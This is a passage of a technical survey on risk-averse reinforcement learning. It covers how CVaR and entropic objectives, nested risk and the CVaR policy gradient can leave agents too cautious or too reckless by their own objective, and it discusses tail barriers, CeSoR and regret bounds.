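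This failure makes the agent overestimate its score, and here it can make it reckless. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* proves that the program's value for a policy is never below that policy's true CVaR. The paper recommends training a separate policy for each target risk level.

Hau and colleagues note that the same recursion correctly evaluates a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the tracked level, and that methods that track accumulated reward, including Bäuerle and Ott's, are unaffected. A similar program also works for the α-quantile, because the planner and the agent both maximise, so the order of the two maximisations doesn't matter. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses this property to help train CVaR agents. For entropic value at risk, a variant of the entropic score whose coefficient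 is optimised rather than set in advance, an earlier program gives the wrong value even for a fixed policy.

The result also qualifies some of the evidence on unnecessary caution. Rigter and colleagues built their two-stage planner on Chow and colleagues' program, so the CVaR the planner preserved may not always have been the best available.

### Applying CVaR afresh at every choice

Distributional reinforcement learning trains an agent to predict the whole distribution of returns from each action, whereas ordinary methods predict only the average. A seemingly easy way to make the agent risk-averse is to have it choose the action whose predicted distribution has the best CVaR at a chosen α. The agent uses the same α at every step and ignores what it has earned so far.

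In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022), Lim and Malik proved that this greedy rule can miss the best policy for both static and nested CVaR. It can fail even when the best policy needs no memory of the past. One of their counterexamples resembles the missed prize task. With numbers that satisfy its conditions, the agent has a 70% chance of earning 1 and stopping. Otherwise it chooses between a sure 0.01 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 70% and otherwise nothing. At α = 0.2, the greedy agent takes the 0.01, because the worst 20% of the gamble's outcomes all pay nothing. The CVaR of the full attempt is then 0.01. If the agent gambled, it would end with nothing in only 9% of attempts, and its CVaR would be 0.55.

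The same thing happens in Bäuerle and Ott's casino. For any α below 0.4, a bet on a single game has a negative CVaR, so a greedy agent refuses the last game. Since it won't bet afterwards, it refuses the game before that for the same reason, and so on back to the first. At α = 0.339, the agent never bets and scores 5, although another policy scores 8.19. If the agent's objective is static CVaR, it is overcautious by that objective. More training wouldn't help, because the fault is in the rule for choosing actions.

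Lim and Malik measured the effect in a three-step task. At each step the agent chooses between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a safer one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. For α above about 0.63, the best fixed policy takes the riskier reward every time. At the last step, the greedy rule switches to the safer reward whenever α is below about 0.83. When α is between those levels, the greedy rule lowers its mean reward without improving its CVaR, because it doesn't account for how the earlier steps spread out the risk.

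Lim and Malik also tried the rule on the Atari game Asterix at α = 0.25. After 30 million training steps, the greedy agent did worse than a risk-neutral agent on both average return and CVaR. The evidence is thin, since the comparison used three training runs and Lim and Malik say longer training might change the result.

Their alternative makes the agent track a running target while it learns the return distributions. It gave better CVaR than the greedy rule in the three-step task, in Asterix and in a test of when to exercise stock options. The options test used simulated prices and real ones from 2016 to 2019, and the advantage was largest at low α. But they did not prove that learning always converges, which *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) also criticises. The theory behind the method covers only tasks whose best CVaR policy needs no memory, as *Beyond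 CVaR* (2025) notes.

### How nested risk compounds

Nested risk makes the repeated judgement part of the objective. The agent applies CVaR to the last step, adds the result to the reward of the step before, applies CVaR again, and continues back to the start:

CVaR_α(R₀ + CVaR_α(R₁ + CVaR_α(R₂ + …)))

Each inner CVaR depends on the situation the agent has reached at that step. The greedy rule applies CVaR to the full distribution of what may follow, while nested CVaR applies it to the scores of later situations, which are already pessimistic.

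Suppose a task has ten independent steps, each with a 5% chance of losing 1 point. The average total loss is 0.5. In the worst 5% of attempts, the agent loses two points or occasionally more, so the static CVaR loss at α = 0.05 is about 2.25. Nested CVaR at the same α averages over the worst 5% of outcomes at each step, where the loss is always 1, so the ten steps add up to a loss of 10. The chance of losing all ten points is about one in ten trillion.

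An agent with static CVaR would stay in the task if it had to lose 3 points to leave, while an agent with nested CVaR would give up as many as 10 points to leave.

In *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), Gagne and Dayan constructed an even starker case at α = 0.1. An agent can accept a certain loss of 4, or take a route that yields 2 in 90% of attempts and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 5. The nested agent accepts the loss of 4. The loss of 5 comes after four unlucky turns, each with a probability of 10%, so at every stage it makes up all of the worst 10% of outcomes and the agent carries it back to the previous stage at full weight. Gagne and Dayan chose the numbers to produce this effect. If each unlucky turn had a probability of 5%, each stage would halve the weight of the loss.

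They then compared three agents in a small grid above a lava pit. Leaving on the right earns 3, leaving on the left loses 2 and falling into the lava loses 15. Each move may slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often as moves to the left. At α = 0.18, the agents behaved differently:

| Agent | How it judges risk | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | Static CVaR from the start | Heads for the goal from every square, even beside the lava |
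| Fixed | CVaR afresh at every square | Heads for the goal, but turns back if it slips |
| Nested | CVaR of later CVaRs | Quits at the start |

An agent that *began* beside the lava with α = 0.18 would quit. The precommitted agent keeps heading for the goal there because those squares are already part of the bad tail it was planning for, and reaching the goal from them improves that tail. All three agents pursue the goal when α is high enough, and all three quit when it is low enough.

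The precommitted agent's route may not be exactly optimal, because Gagne and Dayan computed its policy with Chow and colleagues' program, two years before Hau and colleagues published their counterexample to that program. This doesn't affect the nested agent's decision to quit, which came from a different calculation.

A companion paper, *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), has the agents walk around a lava pit to a goal. The nested agent climbs straight to the far edge of the grid before crossing. The precommitted agent passes closer to the lava at first and keeps further away later, so it becomes more careful after good luck, as in the escaped loss task. The paper also considers a series of favourable stages, each with a 90% chance of winning 1 and a 10% chance of losing 1. Below α = 0.2, every extra stage lowers the nested score. Extra stages raise the score if the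 agent applies CVaR to the total.

### Nested risk isn't always stricter

Muni and colleagues write that nested risk often leads to overly conservative behaviour, citing Lim and Malik. But Lim and Malik say that nested CVaR can be either too conservative or too optimistic, and give an example of each.

A setting from *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* shows how nested CVaR can be too optimistic. The agent earns 1 point if it survives a series of steps, each with a 5% chance of ending the attempt with nothing. At α = 0.1, nested CVaR treats the chance of failure at each step as 50%, so two steps are worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The actual chance of failure over two steps is 9.75%. Failures therefore make up almost all of the worst tenth of attempts, and the static CVaR is only 0.025. If offered a sure 0.1 points instead, an agent using nested CVaR would still take the two steps,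 while one using static CVaR would take the 0.1.

In the ten-step example, the losses rarely all happen together, but in the survival task a single failure loses everything. Extra steps can only increase the chance of that failure, and static CVaR reflects the full accumulated chance.

The nested agent makes both errors in the casino. Below α = 0.4, it never bets, for the same reason as the greedy agent. Above 0.4, a bet on one game has a positive nested score that grows in proportion to the stake, so the agent bets everything every time. At α = 0.508, it ends with nothing in 67% of attempts and has a static CVaR of 0, compared with 5 for not playing.

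Part of the apparent overcaution also comes from comparing the two measures at the same α. In the ten-step task, nested CVaR at α = 0.22 gives the same loss of 2.25 as static CVaR at α = 0.05, so a designer could choose the milder setting. But the matching α depends on the task. With 100 such steps, the static loss at α = 0.05 is about 9.9, and nested CVaR needs an α of about 0.5 to match it. A designer who reuses an α from a static objective, or from a shorter task, may therefore get a far more cautious agent than intended.

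### The case for nested risk

Nested risk is appealing because it lets the agent plan backwards, as a risk-neutral agent does. Ruszczyński (2010), in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes*, derived planning equations for such objectives and a method for solving them. In the discounted setting that Lim and Malik describe, the agent can act optimally based on the current situation alone, without recording past rewards or searching over cut-offs.

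A nested risk measure is also time-consistent, because the plan already accounts for how the agent will judge each later choice. In the missed prize task, the nested agent plans from the start to refuse the gamble, and later does. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a result that a risk measure is time-consistent only if it applies static risk measures repeatedly. A designer who wants the agent to judge risk by a fixed standard at every point, without binding it to an earlier plan, therefore has few alternatives to nesting.

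An agent that judges risk again at every step can be preferable to one that commits to a plan at the start. Beside the lava, the precommitted agent accepts a danger it would refuse if it had started there, because accepting it improves a score calculated at the beginning. This makes sense if one owner bears the gains and losses of the whole attempt, but it is harder to defend if a passenger boards a self-driving vehicle halfway through its shift. The passenger gains nothing from good outcomes the vehicle might have had before then, and might reasonably want the risk judged from the moment of boarding.

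The objection is that nested scores are hard to interpret. According to *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024), nested measures allow step-by-step planning, but static ones are often more intuitive. A designer can check "the average of the worst 5% of attempts" against data, whereas a nested loss of 10 in the ten-step task doesn't correspond to any fraction of attempts that anyone would think to examine.

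Whether the nested agent is overcautious therefore depends on why the designer chose the measure. If the designer wanted caution at every step, the agent is behaving as specified when it quits above the lava. If the designer wanted to limit the worst total outcomes and used nested CVaR because it was easier to compute, the agent was trained on the wrong objective and may be too cautious even though the training worked.

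### Why entropic risk stays consistent

Entropic risk avoids this choice when there is no discounting, because its static and nested versions are the same. The exponential of a sum is a product, so reward that the agent has already earned drops out of the comparison, as wealth does for any CARA agent. For rewards R₁ and R₂ received in turn,

ρ_λ(R₁ + R₂) = ρ_λ(R₁ + ρ_λ(R₂ | what has happened so far))

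An agent can score the last step, treat that score as a guaranteed reward, and work backwards. In *Bridging Distributional And Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning With Provable Regret Bounds*, Liang and Luo (2022) call the feature that makes this possible the independence property, and they use it to build dynamic programs for fixed-length tasks.

In the missed prize task, the chance of winning 10 adds the same amount to the average of exp(−λR) whether or not the agent later gambles, so it can't affect the choice. Neither can the chance of losing 10 in the escaped loss task. The agent accepts both gambles at λ = 0.1 and refuses both at λ = 1. In each case, it makes the same choice at the start and midway.

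The entropic score doesn't compound over steps either, so the agent's caution doesn't depend on whether the designer applies the score to the whole attempt or to each step. At λ = 3, the ten-step task has an entropic loss of about 2.23 both ways, close to the static CVaR loss. Entropic agents aren't less cautious in general, since the designer can make λ as large as they like.

The equivalence fails when the agent discounts future rewards. Many agents count a reward t steps ahead at γᵗ times its value, where γ is slightly below 1. This makes the stakes of a later gamble smaller when judged from the starting point, so the agent is less averse to it, because entropic risk depends on the size of the stakes. The effect is the same as replacing λ with λγᵗ.

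With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the effective coefficient falls to about 0.1 after 22 steps. For the exam gamble that gains 1 or loses 9, the agent plans to accept a failure chance of at most 0.008% now, but about 6% in 22 steps. If it restarts the count when it reaches the later gamble, it applies λ = 1 and returns to the 0.008% threshold. Unlike the reversals under CVaR, this one always makes the agent more cautious than it had planned to be.

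To follow its original plan, the agent must multiply its coefficient λ by γ at each step, so its policy depends on how much time has passed. The recursive version that Bahrami and colleagues study instead uses the same λ at every step and discounts the later score after calculating it. That agent is consistent without tracking time. But its score for a policy is never higher than the entropic score of the discounted total, and the agent stays as wary of distant gambles as of immediate ones.

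## How successful attempts drop out of the learning signal

An agent with a sensible objective and a consistent way of planning can still end up more cautious than its objective calls for, because it never learns what works. The clearest cases come from the standard policy gradient for CVaR, which uses only the worst attempts in each batch. If those attempts all end equally badly, training stops changing the policy, however well the other attempts went.

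### One update of the CVaR policy gradient

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, worked out how to estimate the gradient of CVaR from an agent's own attempts. One update goes as follows:

1. Run N attempts with the current policy and record each return.
2. Sort the returns from worst to best. The one in position αN, rounded up, is the estimated α-quantile, q̂.
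3. Discard every attempt that returned more than q̂.
4. Weight each remaining attempt by Rᵢ − q̂, its distance below the quantile.
5. Change the policy's parameters in the direction

(1/αN) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − q̂) Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

where the first sum covers only the attempts that remain.

With 100 attempts and α = 0.05, the update uses only the worst five. If they returned −50, −41, −35, −33 and −32, then q̂ is −32 and the weights are −18, −9, −3, −1 and 0. No weight is ever positive, so the update only makes the actions in bad attempts less likely. Other actions gain probability only because the probabilities have to sum to 1. The update would be the same whether the other 95 attempts each returned 0 or 1,000.

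Subtracting q̂ accounts for the fact that a change of policy also changes which attempts count as the worst. Tamar and colleagues give an example in which running ordinary policy gradient on the worst attempts, without the subtraction, makes the error in the gradient arbitrarily large. With the subtraction, the estimate is still slightly biased, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. They prove that the method converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, though a much better policy may exist.

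The method worked as intended in their own test, on the game Tetris. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per update, the CVaR agent gave up some average score for better results in its worst games. It avoided building deep wells, which can score many points when a piece fills them but make the stack dangerously high.

### When the worst attempts are all alike

Now suppose that the five worst attempts all returned −32. Then q̂ is also −32, every weight is 0 and the policy doesn't change.

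Greenberg and colleagues call this flat stretch of returns a *tail barrier*. A policy has a β-tail barrier if all its quantiles up to level β are equal, so that at least a fraction β of its attempts share the worst possible return. If β is larger than α, the returns just above the α-quantile are the same as those below it. A very small change of policy then can't affect CVaR, so the true gradient is zero as well as the estimated one.

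Chance could still free the agent. If unusually few attempts in a batch hit the barrier, q̂ rises above it, the bad attempts get negative weights and the policy moves. Greenberg and colleagues proved a limit on how likely this is to happen in any of the next n updates:

P(escape) ≤ n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

In the paper's example, the barrier covers 25% of attempts, α is 5% and each update uses 400 attempts. The chance of escape within a million updates is below 10⁻⁷. On average, 100 of the 400 attempts hit the barrier, and the 5% quantile rises above it only if fewer than 20 do. Larger batches make escape less likely because the batch size N is in the exponent.

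The bound is useful only when the barrier is clearly wider than α. When the barrier covers 10% of attempts, the bound is too loose to be useful over a run of 250 updates. An escape would still be unlikely, because calculating its probability directly gives about 1 in 10,000 per update, or around 2% over the run.

Tamar and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that returns vary continuously, which rules out tail barriers. They argue that this matters little in practice because one can add a tiny amount of smooth noise to the return, and they had no trouble with Tetris, whose scores are discrete. But they started the Tetris training from a policy that ordinary policy gradient had already improved, which probably made a large tie at the lowest score less likely. Adding noise does restore a gradient that discourages the tied attempts, but the gradient's size is proportional to the noise, so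 under plain gradient ascent a tiny amount of noise discourages them only slightly.

This loss of signal is different from "gradient starvation" in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined that term for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains that once a network can classify examples using one quickly learned feature, those examples contribute little gradient, and the network may never learn the other features. In CVaR training, the signal instead disappears because the method discards successes and the remaining failures are all equally bad.

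### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues observed this failure in the Guarded Maze, which has a short route past the guard and a long, safe route. The maze measures 8 by 8 steps. The agent starts at a random point in the lower-left quarter and chooses a direction at each step, with a little noise added to each move. An attempt can last 160 steps, but the agent loses one point per step only for the first 32. An agent that reaches neither the guard nor the target therefore always scores −32.

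Each agent trained for 250 updates of 400 attempts, and the risk-averse agents used α = 0.05. At the start, about 70% of attempts reached the target by the short route and 10% by the long one. The CVaR agent soon began to avoid the short route, because attempts with high tolls made up the worst 5%. The share of attempts that took the long route rose to as much as 50% by around the 15th update.

None of those long-route attempts was among the worst 5%. After about ten updates, the worst 5% in most batches were all attempts that had reached neither the guard nor the target. They all scored −32, so the gradient was zero. The policy kept changing for a while because the optimiser, Adam, carries momentum from earlier updates. But those updates had favoured staying away from the guard, so the momentum didn't help. In the 30th batch, about 90% of attempts scored −32.

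The final policies scored as follows:

| Training | Route | Average return | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | Short | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | Never reaches the target | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR, the modified method | Long | 2 | −7 |

Part of the agent's caution follows from its objective. The toll on the short route averages about 76 points in the worst 5% of crossings, while never reaching the target loses only 32, so giving up is better than the short route by the agent's own measure. The rest comes from failing to learn the long route, which scores −7, 25 points of CVaR better than giving up.

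The cap on the step penalty also matters. If the penalty had applied to all 160 steps, giving up would have scored −160, and even the short route would have been better.

More data would not have solved the problem. Successes can help only by pushing q̂ above −32, so the agent would have to succeed in more than 95% of its attempts before training began to discourage the remaining failures.

### A stuck agent isn't always timid

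A zero gradient leaves the policy unchanged, and that policy may be risky. *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two options. One has an 80% chance of losing 1 point and otherwise loses nothing, while the other always loses 0.5 points. The second is better on average and less risky, so both a risk-neutral and a risk-averse agent should choose it.

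Suppose the agent maximises CVaR at α = 0.1 and starts by choosing each option half the time. It then loses 1 point in 40% of attempts. Since the worst tenth of attempts all lose 1 point, the gradient is zero, and the agent keeps choosing the worse option half the time. The same happens from any starting policy that picks the worse option more than 12.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues likewise found that the gradient of nested CVaR at α = 0.1 was zero for a significant fraction of random starting policies.

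Whether the agent gets stuck being timid or reckless therefore depends on which behaviour produces the tied returns. In the maze, that behaviour was failing to reach anything, but here it is taking a bad gamble.

### Too far behind and too many servers

Greenberg and colleagues found two other kinds of overcaution, both at α = 0.01. In their Driving Game, the leading car chooses a new manoeuvre 20 times in 30 seconds. Each choice has a 0.2% chance of being an emergency brake, so about 4% of attempts contain at least one. The car behind sees its distance from the leading car and their relative speed with a delay of 0.7 seconds. The standard CVaR method learned to stay too far back and had a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral driver.

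Greenberg and colleagues trace the zero gradient in detail only for the maze, so the cause here may be a lack of data rather than a tail barrier. With 400 attempts per update and α = 0.01, the method keeps four, and the one at the quantile has zero weight, so at most three attempts affect each update.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment at α = 0.05 with 80 attempts per update, using Greenberg and colleagues' code for the modified method. The standard method again did worse than the modified one on both average and CVaR. This makes it less likely that the first result was due to one unlucky choice of settings.

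The other task is to run between three and ten servers for an hour. About three requests arrive each second, and a server needs one second on average to handle one. Once every 72 hours on average, an unexpected event doubles the rate of arrivals, which then gradually falls back. The agent can add or remove one server per minute, but a new one takes two minutes to start. The agent loses 1 point for each second a request waits and 2 points per second for each server.

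The table shows costs relative to the risk-neutral agent's, which are set to 100. The standard method's costs are calculated from the percentages Greenberg and colleagues report.

| Training | Usual number of servers | Adds servers at peaks? | Average cost | Average cost in the worst 1% of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 4 | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| Standard CVaR | 8 | No | about 160 | about 67 |
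| CeSoR | 5 | Yes | 107 | 56 |

The standard method partly worked here, cutting the cost of the worst hours by about a third compared with risk-neutral training. But CeSoR did better in those hours and was much cheaper the rest of the time, because it learned to respond to a surge instead of paying for eight servers every hour. The standard agent does act, but it is overcautious by its own objective because CeSoR found a policy with a better CVaR.

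### Separating bad luck from bad choices

A low return can come from difficult conditions or from poor actions. The standard method doesn't distinguish between the two, so it discards a good strategy whenever that strategy does well. CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft-Risk) addresses this by learning from all attempts at first and by making difficult conditions more common during training.

The first part, soft risk, replaces α with a training level α′ that starts at 1 and falls steadily to the target. At update m of M, it is

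α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) · m/(0.8M))

At the beginning of training, even the best attempts count, so a tie among the worst can't remove the whole signal. With a target of 0.05, α′ falls to about 0.41 halfway through training and reaches 0.05 after 80% of the updates. Later work on language models used a similar schedule.

The second part uses the cross-entropy method, a technique for sampling rare events. After each batch, it changes the simulator's settings to make the conditions in the lowest-return attempts more frequent. In the maze, it raises the guard's probability of appearing and the average toll. A fifth of each batch (half in the server task) still uses the original settings, so the agent keeps training under normal conditions. Once the agent avoids the guard, tolls no longer affect its returns, and the settings gradually return to normal.

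The algorithm gives these oversampled attempts less weight to compensate. If the correction were exact, oversampling would reduce noise without changing the objective. But Greenberg and colleagues limit the weights to between 1/5 and 5, which leaves the hardest conditions somewhat overrepresented. This may explain some of CeSoR's caution early in training, when α′ is still high.

They also tested each part alone. In the maze, oversampling without the gradual schedule failed the same way as the standard method. With the gradual schedule but no oversampling, the agent could learn from successful attempts, but the agent learned the short, risky route. In the driving and server tasks, both partial versions had a worse average and CVaR than the full method.

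The schedule's failure in the maze is surprising because the long route had the better score for most of training. Based on the average returns in the table, and ignoring differences in trip time, the short route scores better only while α′ is above about 0.76, and the schedule falls below that level a fifth of the way through. But according to Greenberg and colleagues, by the time the agent had reason to leave the short route, it had stopped trying the long one and had no successful attempts to learn from.

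Starting from a policy trained by ordinary policy gradient doesn't help in the maze either, since that policy already takes the short route. Starting this way did no harm in Tetris. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) note in *Return Capping* that the gradual schedule can leave an agent stuck near the risk-neutral policy when the best risk-averse policy is very different. The schedule is meant to reduce overcaution, but in such cases it can leave the agent taking too much risk.

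CeSoR also needs some control over training conditions. This is easy in a simulator but much harder on a public road, where researchers cannot make emergency braking happen more often. Later methods avoid this requirement, for example by capping high returns instead of discarding them.

### Do distributional methods have the same fault?

Greenberg and colleagues found that distributional reinforcement learning didn't help in the Guarded Maze, even though it can learn from successful attempts too. When the agent used CVaR both in training and in choosing its final actions, its average return and CVaR were both −32, the same as the standard policy gradient. When it trained normally and used CVaR only to choose its final actions, its CVaR was −39.

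They argue that the agent still chooses actions according to the lowest returns, without separating bad conditions from bad strategies. The argument is plausible for this maze. Reapplying CVaR to choose each action can make an agent overcautious even when its predictions are perfect, but the long route avoids the guard, so this flaw shouldn't deter the agent from taking it. But they did not trace the learning process as they did for the policy gradient, and they tested only one task.

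Luo and colleagues also got poor results from distributional methods, in a simulated moon landing and three simulated control tasks. They instead attribute these results to the methods optimising something other than the CVaR of the whole attempt. Distributional agents can therefore be just as timid in practice, but there is weaker evidence that blindness to success is the reason.

### How widely the failure occurs

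The maze result also appeared in other versions of the task. Luo and colleagues used a 6-by-6 grid with α = 0.1 and 50 attempts per update. An untrained agent usually found neither the goal nor the risky square, so many attempts had the same low return. Across ten runs, the gradient was zero most of the time. Luo and Delage found the same failure in 2026 with a neural network and 20 attempts per update. But all these mazes derive from the original one, so they are weak evidence of how common tail barriers are in other tasks.

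In some other experiments, the standard method learned slowly but did not fail. In Luo and Delage's version of the pendulum task, it learned more slowly than the other methods but stayed well away from the risky region. Two of the newer methods did not do so consistently.

Luo and Delage also cast doubt on the earlier HalfCheetah and Ant results, in which the CVaR agent ended up near its starting point. They excluded both tasks because an agent can sometimes earn a high return there while wandering around. Ending near the start is therefore weaker evidence of overcaution than it first appears.

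Mead and colleagues point out that the basic algorithm credits every action with the return of the whole attempt and doesn't estimate how good each situation was to begin with. Both weaknesses make learning harder, even for a risk-neutral agent. They could explain some of the slow learning elsewhere, but not the zero gradient in the maze.

All of these experiments took place in simulation. Greenberg and colleagues' networks were very small, with no middle layer in the maze, 32 units in the driving task and 16 in the server task. A larger network would not by itself remove a tail barrier, because the weights are zero whatever the policy's architecture. A reward that distinguishes failures from one another could remove it, for example by giving partial credit for getting closer to the target. When returns vary continuously, exact ties are rare and the theorem no longer applies, but the standard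 method still discards most of each batch.

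## How much data tail objectives need and how methods reduce it

A risk-averse agent can learn slowly even when its worst attempts aren't tied, because measuring rare bad outcomes takes many attempts. The objective itself requires some of these attempts, and no algorithm can avoid them on the hardest tasks. The rest are due to algorithms that waste data. Four newer methods waste less, and their results help show how much of the caution in earlier experiments came from a failure to learn.

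### Where the factor of 1/α comes from

The standard CVaR policy gradient trains on a fraction α of its attempts. To learn from 100 attempts, it has to run 2,000 at α = 0.05 and 10,000 at α = 0.01.

An algorithm that discarded nothing would still need more data at stricter levels. The reason appears in an argument by Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*. A simplified version assumes that all returns lie between 0 and 1 and uses the variational form of CVaR, which takes the best cut-off and subtracts the average shortfall below it, divided by α:

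1. A cut-off of 0 scores 0, because no return falls below it. The best cut-off must score at least 0 too.
2. The average shortfall below the best cut-off is therefore at most α.
3. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance no larger than its average, so the variance of the shortfall is also at most α.
4. After N attempts, the standard error of the average shortfall is at most √(α/N). Dividing by α gives an error in CVaR of at most about 1/√(αN).

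If N grows in proportion to 1/α, the error stays under the same limit.

*Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* proves that some tasks need this much data. The proof uses pairs of gambles that are hard to tell apart. At α = 0.05, if one slot machine pays 1 point with probability 95% and another with probability 96%, their averages differ by only 0.01, but their CVaRs are 0 and 0.2. The difference in their failure rates reaches two standard errors after about 1,700 plays. At α = 0.01, two machines with the same CVaR gap would fail 1% and 0.8% of the time, and reaching the same standard takes about 8,900 plays.

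### What the proofs cover

Theorists measure how far an agent falls short while learning by its *regret*. For CVaR, this is the gap between the best achievable CVaR and the CVaR of the policy the agent used, added up over K attempts. For tasks with S situations, A actions and returns between 0 and 1, the same paper proved that any algorithm, at any α below 0.5, has expected regret at least of order √(SAK/α) on some task. The average gap per attempt then shrinks no faster than √(SA/(αK)), so reaching a given gap takes a number of attempts proportional to 1/α.

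The paper also described an algorithm that matches this rate if returns vary continuously and their probability density never falls too low. Without that condition, the guarantee was only of order √(SAK)/α, which would let the data requirement grow as 1/α². At α = 0.05, the better rate corresponds to 20 times as much data as at α = 1, and the weaker rate to 400 times as much. Chen proved that the algorithm achieves the better rate without the condition, once K is large enough.

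This result matters for overcaution because the old condition ruled out tied returns, which cause tail barriers. A return exactly at the cut-off has no shortfall, so ties there add nothing to the error in Chen's argument. Ties can therefore stop the standard policy gradient, but this is a weakness of that method and doesn't make CVaR itself impossible to learn efficiently.

The guarantee applies only to an algorithm that keeps a table of every situation and already knows how rewards are distributed, not to policy gradients with neural networks. It also contains extra terms proportional to 1/α that fade slowly. With 10 situations, 4 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.05, Chen's conditions imply that the main term dominates only after roughly 6.4 billion attempts, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm may do much better than its worst-case bound, but the proof doesn't establish that the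 data needed scales with 1/α in a short training run.

Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, studied nested CVaR, which applies the risk measure again at every step. They proved upper and lower bounds on regret that nearly match in how they grow with the number of attempts. In the extreme case, where the agent maximises its worst possible return, regret stays below a constant however long the agent trains. The worst case depends only on which outcomes are possible, so once the agent has seen them all, it doesn't need to estimate their probabilities. However, a very unlikely outcome may take a long time to appear.

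Entropic risk can require far more data. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower bound on regret that grows exponentially with both λ and the number of steps in an attempt. The bound holds for any algorithm whose regret grows roughly as the square root of the total number of steps.

A ten-step task shows where the exponential data requirement comes from. Suppose an agent earns 10 points on each attempt, except for about one in 22,000, when it earns nothing. At λ = 1, this rare failure lowers the entropic score from 10 to 9.31. At λ = 0.1, it lowers the score by less than 0.001, and CVaR at α = 0.05 falls by only about 0.01. An agent with λ = 1 therefore has to estimate the frequency of an event that it may not see in its first 20,000 attempts. Raising λ may require more precision than the data can provide.

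### Whether scarce data makes an agent timid

Errors from small samples can make an agent too cautious or too reckless. If the exam gamble from earlier, which gains 1 point or loses 9, has a 2% chance of failure, its CVaR at α = 0.1 is −1, so the agent should decline. But if the agent judges the gamble from 20 tries, there is a 67% chance that it sees no failures, estimates the CVaR as 1 and accepts. If the true chance of failure is 0.5%, the CVaR is 0.5 and the agent should accept. There is a 10% chance that it sees a failure in 20 tries and declines, so in this example scarce data causes recklessness more often than overcaution.

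An agent that wrongly accepts a gamble keeps taking it and eventually sees the losses, but one that wrongly declines gets no more evidence, so its mistake can last. The algorithms behind the CVaR bounds counter this by raising the estimated value of rarely tried actions, which makes the agent try them again. The standard policy gradient makes no such adjustment and relies on the randomness of its own policy to retry them. If declining gives the same return every time, a policy that almost always declines produces almost no learning signal.

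In a task where training doesn't get stuck at doing nothing, one would expect slow learning but no particular lean towards caution. *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient* (Kim and Min, 2024) tests such a task, a version of blackjack. The player adds up random numbers between 0 and 4 and can stop at any time, but going over 21 brings a penalty of about 30 points. The policy's only parameter is the total at which it tends to stop, and the best value at α = 0.1 is about 14.2.

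Kim and Min started some runs at the risk-neutral value, between 16 and 17, and others at 13.5. The standard gradient was slower than their method from both starting points. If training ended early, the runs that started at the risk-neutral value would still be too bold, and those that started at 13.5 would still be too cautious.

In the betting game from Mead and colleagues' experiments, training can easily settle on betting nothing. The player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. At α = 0.2, the agent trained with the standard CVaR gradient learned to bet nothing, for a CVaR of about 0. This is overcautious by the agent's own objective, since even the crude policy of always betting an eighth of one's tokens has a CVaR of about 1.2 tokens.

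They also ran the Guarded Maze without the limit on step penalties, so giving up was the worst option by the agent's own measure. In six runs at α = 0.05, the standard method still never produced a policy that reached the target.

A stronger algorithm only partly solved the problem. Mead and colleagues trained on only the worst attempts using PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that estimates how good each situation is and limits the size of each update. In the same maze, two of six runs found the safe route, one took the risky route and three never reached the target. In a road-navigation task, two of eight runs with this method failed to reach the goal.

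These experiments fit the idea that scarce data makes agents timid mainly when inaction is easy to learn and hard to unlearn. But they don't separate the effect of the number of attempts from the effect of how the algorithm uses them, which would require running the same algorithm with much more data.

### How to read the repairs

The table compares each of the four newer methods with the standard CVaR policy gradient, in the tasks where the evidence supports a comparison.

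| Method | What it changes | Gain in CVaR | Gain in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture policy | Blends in a risk-neutral policy that can learn from every attempt | Driving | Driving |
| Predictive weights | Weights each reward by the predicted chance of a bad attempt | Not established | Stock trading |
| Return Capping | Lowers high returns to a cap and keeps those attempts | Betting, maze, moon landing | Betting, maze |
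| Quantile term | Adds a second way to estimate the same objective | Maze, moon landing | Maze, moon landing |

Some of these entries are inferences. Mead and colleagues report CVaR for Return Capping, and the average of a set of returns is never lower than its CVaR. A betting policy with a positive CVaR therefore also has a better average than never betting. In the mazes, an agent that reaches the target safely has a better CVaR and a better average than one that wanders until time runs out.

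The standard agent was trained to maximise CVaR, so a gain in CVaR over that agent shows that it had failed to learn its objective. If average reward improves as well, the standard agent was giving up reward without getting any extra safety. Telling whether it was timid, reckless or incompetent still requires looking at its behaviour.

### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

Luo and colleagues start from the observation that many tasks call for caution only in some situations. A driver on an empty motorway, for example, can do what a risk-neutral driver would do. Their mixture policy chooses action a in situation s with probability

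π(a | s) = w(s) π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) πₙ(a | s)

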